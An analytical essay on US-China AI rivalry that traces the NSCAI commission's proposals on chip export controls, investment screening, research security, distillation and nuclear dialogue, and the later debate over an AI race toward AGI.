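China is still behind in making chips. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, judged that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC. It quoted an industry analyst who said that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. By that measure, the commission got the lead it wanted. But the gap was about the same before the controls, so they may have stopped China from closing it or made little difference.

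Comparing sectors doesn't settle whether export controls work either. Fang (2025), in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*, reported CSET's finding that China had made little progress in lithography in five years despite state support. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that China had progressed most in sectors without export controls. One would expect this pattern if controls worked, but also if governments controlled the technologies that were hardest to copy, and CSIS thinks that technical and market complexity best predicts China's progress. It adds that Beijing was already trying to replace foreign equipment before the modern controls, which weakens the common objection that the controls gave China the idea.

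The strongest evidence that the controls had an effect is how SMIC now makes advanced chips. Without EUV machines, it has to use immersion machines and expose the same layer several times to draw lines finer than they can print at once. This takes longer and spoils more chips. Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process this way, at much higher cost than TSMC's, and that it could still give Huawei a source of near-frontier AI chips that sanctions can't cut off. The controls have made advanced chips more expensive for China but haven't prevented their production, which is all the commissioners had promised. Their draft order said controls were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

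Export controls have affected China's AI less than its chipmaking. The United States tightened its chip rules again in December 2024 and January 2025, but China's AI industry remained competitive with America's, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Chinese models are now months behind the best American ones, while Chinese chipmaking is years behind. Chinese developers can make up for some of the chip shortage by using chips they already hold, renting chips abroad and training models more efficiently.

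### Investors

A Chinese investor can also learn about a technology by buying part of the company that makes it. The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. But NSCAI found that investors who bought a stake in an American AI or chip company without taking control mostly didn't have to notify CFIUS. With few exceptions, filing was required only if the company's technology was already under export control.

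In 2018 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to list the "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed protection. By March 2021 the department had not named any. Its expert committee on the subject did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020.

The commissioners wanted Congress to separate investment screening from export controls. The Treasury would draw up its own list of sensitive technologies, and investors from China, Russia and a few other countries would have to report any stake in a company working on them. Screening does less damage than an export control because the government can review a deal and approve it, so the commissioners wanted broad screening and narrow export controls. Investors from allied countries with a good record would get faster reviews.

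Congress had not passed the filing rule by the end of 2025, but the Trump administration promised the fast track to allied investors in February 2025, and the Treasury began to set it up. Washington's attention had meanwhile moved to American investment in China. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing and some kinds of AI. The filing proposal wouldn't have covered these investments, but officials can't use the new restrictions to find out who is buying into American start-ups.

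### Laboratories and the people in them

Universities were harder to protect because they publish most of what they learn. A 1985 presidential directive says fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and NSCAI wanted to keep that policy. Its research security proposals, meant to prevent foreign theft or exploitation of research, focused on countering concealment and hacking.

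The commissioners considered cybersecurity perhaps the most important part of protecting research. They wrote that someone who steals a trained AI model or its training data has essentially obtained "a final product". They wanted funding agencies to reward laboratories that met federal security standards, and the government to arrange secure cloud storage for sensitive work. They also proposed an independent centre to help universities judge the risk of foreign partnerships, since few universities could investigate a Chinese institute that used a second name to hide its links to the army.

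NSCAI also wanted more openness about China's talent-recruitment programmes, which pay scientists abroad to bring their expertise to China. Taking a second job is usually legal, but the FBI had found that participants often had incentives to hand over research done in the United States. The commission proposed uniform disclosure rules for all federal grant applicants and asked Congress to require the programmes' recruiters to register as foreign agents.

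The commission's visa proposals were milder than existing policy in one respect. A proclamation that President Trump issued in May 2020 automatically barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. The commission proposed case-by-case review instead, but it would have applied that review to applicants from more countries and banned anyone who deliberately hid an affiliation.

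The commissioners concluded that countering Beijing "does not require severing most ties" between researchers in the two countries. One practical reason was that between 85% and 90% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in the United States stay afterwards, so American laboratories gain far more of these researchers than they lose.

The government adopted much of the programme. Two months before the final report, Congress ordered standard disclosure for federally funded researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act barred participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards and told the National Science Foundation to set up an organization for sharing information on research security. The foundation announced it in 2024 as the SECURE Center, led by the University of Washington. It closely resembles the centre the commissioners had described. The visa proposal failed,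 as President Biden kept the 2020 proclamation in force.

The Justice Department had already gone further than disclosure rules in 2018, when it began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage. The programme came to include cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese ties on grant forms. VOA (2020) reported that it had swept up Chinese and Chinese American researchers, and that universities and Chinese American groups were pushing back. Several cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later and acknowledged that the initiative had helped create a perception of bias.

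By then it had frightened many people who had done nothing wrong. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving does not mean a scientist will leave. Even so, a scientist who moves to China can legally take years of American training there. If research security drives out even a modest share of scientists who would otherwise have stayed, it could transfer more knowledge to China than it protects.

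### Distillation

In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, as OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of doing in early 2025. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers everywhere use the technique, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

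The commissioners' tools were not designed to stop distillation. Export controls on equipment stop machines at a border, CFIUS examines investors, visa officers examine people, and laboratory security protects files. A company distilling a model avoids all of these checks because it needs only access to a service that the model's owner sells to the public. The commissioners had worried about thieves copying a trained model, but distillation can reproduce much of what a model does without the original leaving its owner's servers. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control, wouldn't have prevented distillation either, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

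Distillation alone can't explain how close Chinese models have come to American ones, because a company also needs skilled researchers and a lot of computing power to turn another model's answers into a competitive model.

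## From the commission's report to Washington's "AI race"

Americans were talking about an AI race with China before the commission existed. In 2018 the researchers Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote that a Google search for "AI arms race" produced more than 50,000 results, up from fewer than 300 before 2016. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in spring 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

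In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. By July 2019, four months before the interim report, The Intercept (2019) was mocking the fear of an "ever-widening Dystopia Gap" with China. Talk of a race was therefore already under way when the commission gave it the backing of a bipartisan official body and turned it into draft laws.

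### Laws, jobs and a think tank

The commissioners approached Congress before their final report was finished. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, sent in March 2020, came with draft legislative text. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, published with the final report, Ylli Bajraktari wrote that members of Congress and their staff had worked closely with the commission.

Sixteen of the commission's larger proposals relate to competition with China and have a reasonably clear outcome so far. The government achieved five: subsidies for chip factories, standard disclosure by federally funded researchers, a research security centre, a public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and a matching commitment from China. It partly achieved four: the chip tax credit, allied controls on chipmaking equipment, faster reviews for allied investors, and talks with China about AI.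 It has made no progress on the other seven: the vice president's council, the yearly technology strategy, the $32 billion for research, compulsory filing by Chinese investors, case-by-case visa reviews, the single coalition of democracies, and an academy to train civilian technologists for the government.

That is a respectable record for an advisory body, but it overstates the commission's influence. Semiconductor companies were also lobbying for the subsidies, and human control of nuclear weapons was already American policy. The commission had the least success in asking the White House to reorganize itself, the proposal on which it had the fewest allies.

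Jason Matheny is the best example of influence through people. He founded CSET, served on the commission, joined the White House in March 2021 and became head of RAND, a large research organization, in 2022. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the October 2022 chip controls to a group of officials, including Matheny, who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. But the commissioners had warned against sweeping controls on chips, so these officials did not get that policy from the final report. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of computing power as a choke point to researchers working on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and partly to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Matheny had also worked there.

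In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt set up a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the commission's work, and Bajraktari went with him to run it. Much of that work carried over into the think tank's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a January memo to the president. Its first recommendation is to "Organize to Win"; the commission had told the government in its final report to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The memo also recommends a small team of technology strategists in the vice president's office, a reduced version of the council that the commissioners had proposed but that was never created.

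Repeated language is the weakest evidence of influence. The same staff using the same phrases four years later shows only that they haven't changed their minds. Other people talk about winning because politicians and companies have always talked that way. Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, wrote in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* (2021) that the national media had paid little attention to the final report, while senior officials were reading it with admiration. If so, the commission mattered most to people who already agreed with it.

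### From narrow AI to AGI

The memo's subject was AGI, which NSCAI had set aside in its 2019 interim report. The commissioners judged machines "far inferior" to people at applying what they learn in one task to another, noted that experts disagreed about when AGI might arrive, and chose to concentrate on "narrow" AI, which handles particular kinds of task. They also wrote that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project". NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, part of the final report, still credited AI with only "narrow and deep competencies" and listed more general AI as one of several frontiers for research. But the commissioners had noticed that new language models could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's, which few experts had expected five years earlier.

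The prospect of AGI changes what it means to win the race. With narrow AI, a country gains an advantage in one field after another, with no finish line. The commissioners wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that the "race for AI supremacy" was unlike the race to the moon. People who believe in a race to AGI think it may have a finish line. A system that can do AI research could help build a better system, which could build a better one still, until whoever started first was too far ahead to catch. If that is right, coming second is worth very little and any delay could be disastrous.

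These ideas reached the Biden administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer describes officials who came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let the first country to build it dominate for good. In public, they used milder language. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) bases its outline of the administration's industrial policy on an April 2023 speech in which Jake Sullivan promised a "small yard and high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies.

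In November 2024 a second congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further and asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill its orders ahead of others. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

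The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison. In the 1940s no company was trying to build an atomic bomb, so the government had to do it. When the proposal was made, American companies were already spending far more on AI than the government was, and the proposal would mainly have given them more money and priority access to supplies.

The Special Competitive Studies Project went further two months later. It wanted several Manhattan-style programmes at once, including an AGI computing cluster on a military base run by a general, and asked the National Security Council for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned into weapons. It also called for export controls on source code and training data, although the commissioners had not tried to control algorithms. In its memo, the project admitted that the United States led in frontier models and attracted almost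 nine times as much private AI investment as China. It argued that action was urgent because China generated about twice as much electricity and had two government-backed institutes devoted to AGI, while the United States had no national AGI programme.

Schmidt soon changed his position. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, another military supplier. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals would see it as a threat and try to sabotage it. They also warned that officials who found losing the race unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They called the result "global Russian roulette". That January, Wang had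 bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but dropped the focus on AGI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the plan's omission of AGI, a term without a clear definition. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world running on American technology instead of China's. Because this is a contest for customers, Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, whereas someone who expects a race to AGI would want to deny China those chips. Sacks's view is also closer to the interim report, in which the commission feared that China would lead in applying AI.

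### China as an argument against regulation

Many companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for a less active government, though the commissioners had used it to argue for the opposite. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

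The most ambitious attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this reasoning assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down, and that getting ahead without rules makes a country safer. He disputes all three assumptions. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains very little. An opponent of regulation could reply that a narrow gap makes every month of delay more dangerous, but this would be true only if a brief lead brought a large and lasting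 benefit, which the commissioners asserted in 2021 without defending.

The argument is also easy to misuse because it can be made against any rule. AI Now has complained that companies invoke the race against antitrust and privacy law too. Opponents can say a regulation "helps China" whether it would delay American developers by a week or a year, but only the longer delay could plausibly affect who leads.

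### Talking to Beijing

Later talk of an AI race left out much of what the commissioners had wanted to discuss with China. In the final report's ninth chapter, NSCAI said that winning had two prerequisites, one of which was rules for continued cooperation with competitors, and proposed a regular, high-level dialogue on science and technology. NSCAI's blueprint put the State Department in charge. The two countries would work together on problems such as climate change, disease and natural disasters, and would also raise complaints about data, standards and intellectual property. A separate security dialogue would deal with AI weapons and the risk of accidental escalation, so that a trade dispute couldn't stop talks about avoiding war.

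NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorize a nuclear launch, and press China and Russia to do the same. This advice came partly from arms control experts. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reported that they had met the commission's representatives in November 2020 and urged them to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions and to raise the subject with Moscow and Beijing. All of the experts' recommendations appeared in the final report in some form.

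The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge, but still thought it could help. They mistakenly called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, but went on to describe an assurance problem, in which no government wants a machine that might start a nuclear war by accident, but one may build it out of fear that its rival already has. A promise can help by reducing that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unenforceable promise is worthless because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. This difference also explains why they sought a nuclear pledge from Beijing while dismissing Chinese and Russian promises on autonomous weapons as probably "empty", since an army may gain from autonomous weapons even if its enemies have none.

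The nuclear proposal had more success than almost any other in the final report. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop". American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and on 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project appeared three days later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, a precedent for automating launch decisions.

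Cooperation on technology did less well. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they restricted it to basic research and left out AI and other emerging technologies. In spring 2026 conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international AI rules on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Yet Transformer cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. This is the kind of argument the commissioners meant by airing complaints, though they had also hoped for joint research.

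### Is China racing?

The critics' best evidence is in China's own plans. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, is the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, and Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on adoption and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 90% penetration by 2030. In the five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A state AGI programme would probably need to pool the country's computing power, and Beijing has not done so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

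Defenders of the race can point to the two Beijing institutes in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo, and to the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhu Songchun, who leads one of the institutes, doubts that enlarging language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body. China could have a secret programme that public plans wouldn't reveal, but it would need a great many advanced chips, which China is short of.

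The critics are right that China's published plans don't describe a race to AGI, but the case for a broader rivalry is much stronger, and a country can be a serious competitor without such a race. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a survey of Chinese policy up to May 2026, describes the two countries' ambitions for scale and international reach as comparable. China still wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, its army is buying AI, and its companies compete with American ones for users everywhere.

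Klare objected that the commission had revived the Cold War, with a new "gap" to frighten Congress. The comparison is only partly fair. American politicians in the late 1950s claimed that the Soviet Union was already ahead in missiles, when it was behind, whereas the commissioners said that the United States was ahead in AI but might lose its lead. Klare was more persuasive in predicting that Chinese scholars would suffer discrimination however carefully officials managed the new checks.

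Critics also say that companies promoting the idea of an AI race benefit from it. Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. This financial interest is a good reason to check such figures, though they may still be accurate.

The most serious charge is that talk of a race could help cause one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, and China's plans of 2025 and 2026 suggest that nearly a decade of American race talk hasn't yet pushed Beijing into a race to AGI. The mechanism is still plausible, because the commissioners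 reacted to China's 2017 plan in much the same way.

Defenders answer that being unprepared is the greater danger. CNAS made this case in *Artificial Intel* (2019), which welcomed the interim report under the subtitle "Time Is Not On America's Side". If the United States prepares for a rivalry that turns out to be milder than feared, it will have wasted some money, but if it does nothing and the rivalry is real, it may not be able to catch up. This argument works well for research budgets and chip factories but badly for a race to AGI, because racing has dangers of its own. Rendall and colleagues list three: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI.

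Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that even someone worried about the last of these should want America well ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to make AI safe. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had earlier urged democracies to outpace their rivals, but in September he called for a slowdown. President Trump played down the idea, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that the United States was leading China and would continue to.

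In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so the United States could probably wait that long and still lead. If a government won't give up even a few weeks of its lead, it can't also defend the race by arguing that a lead gives it time for safety.
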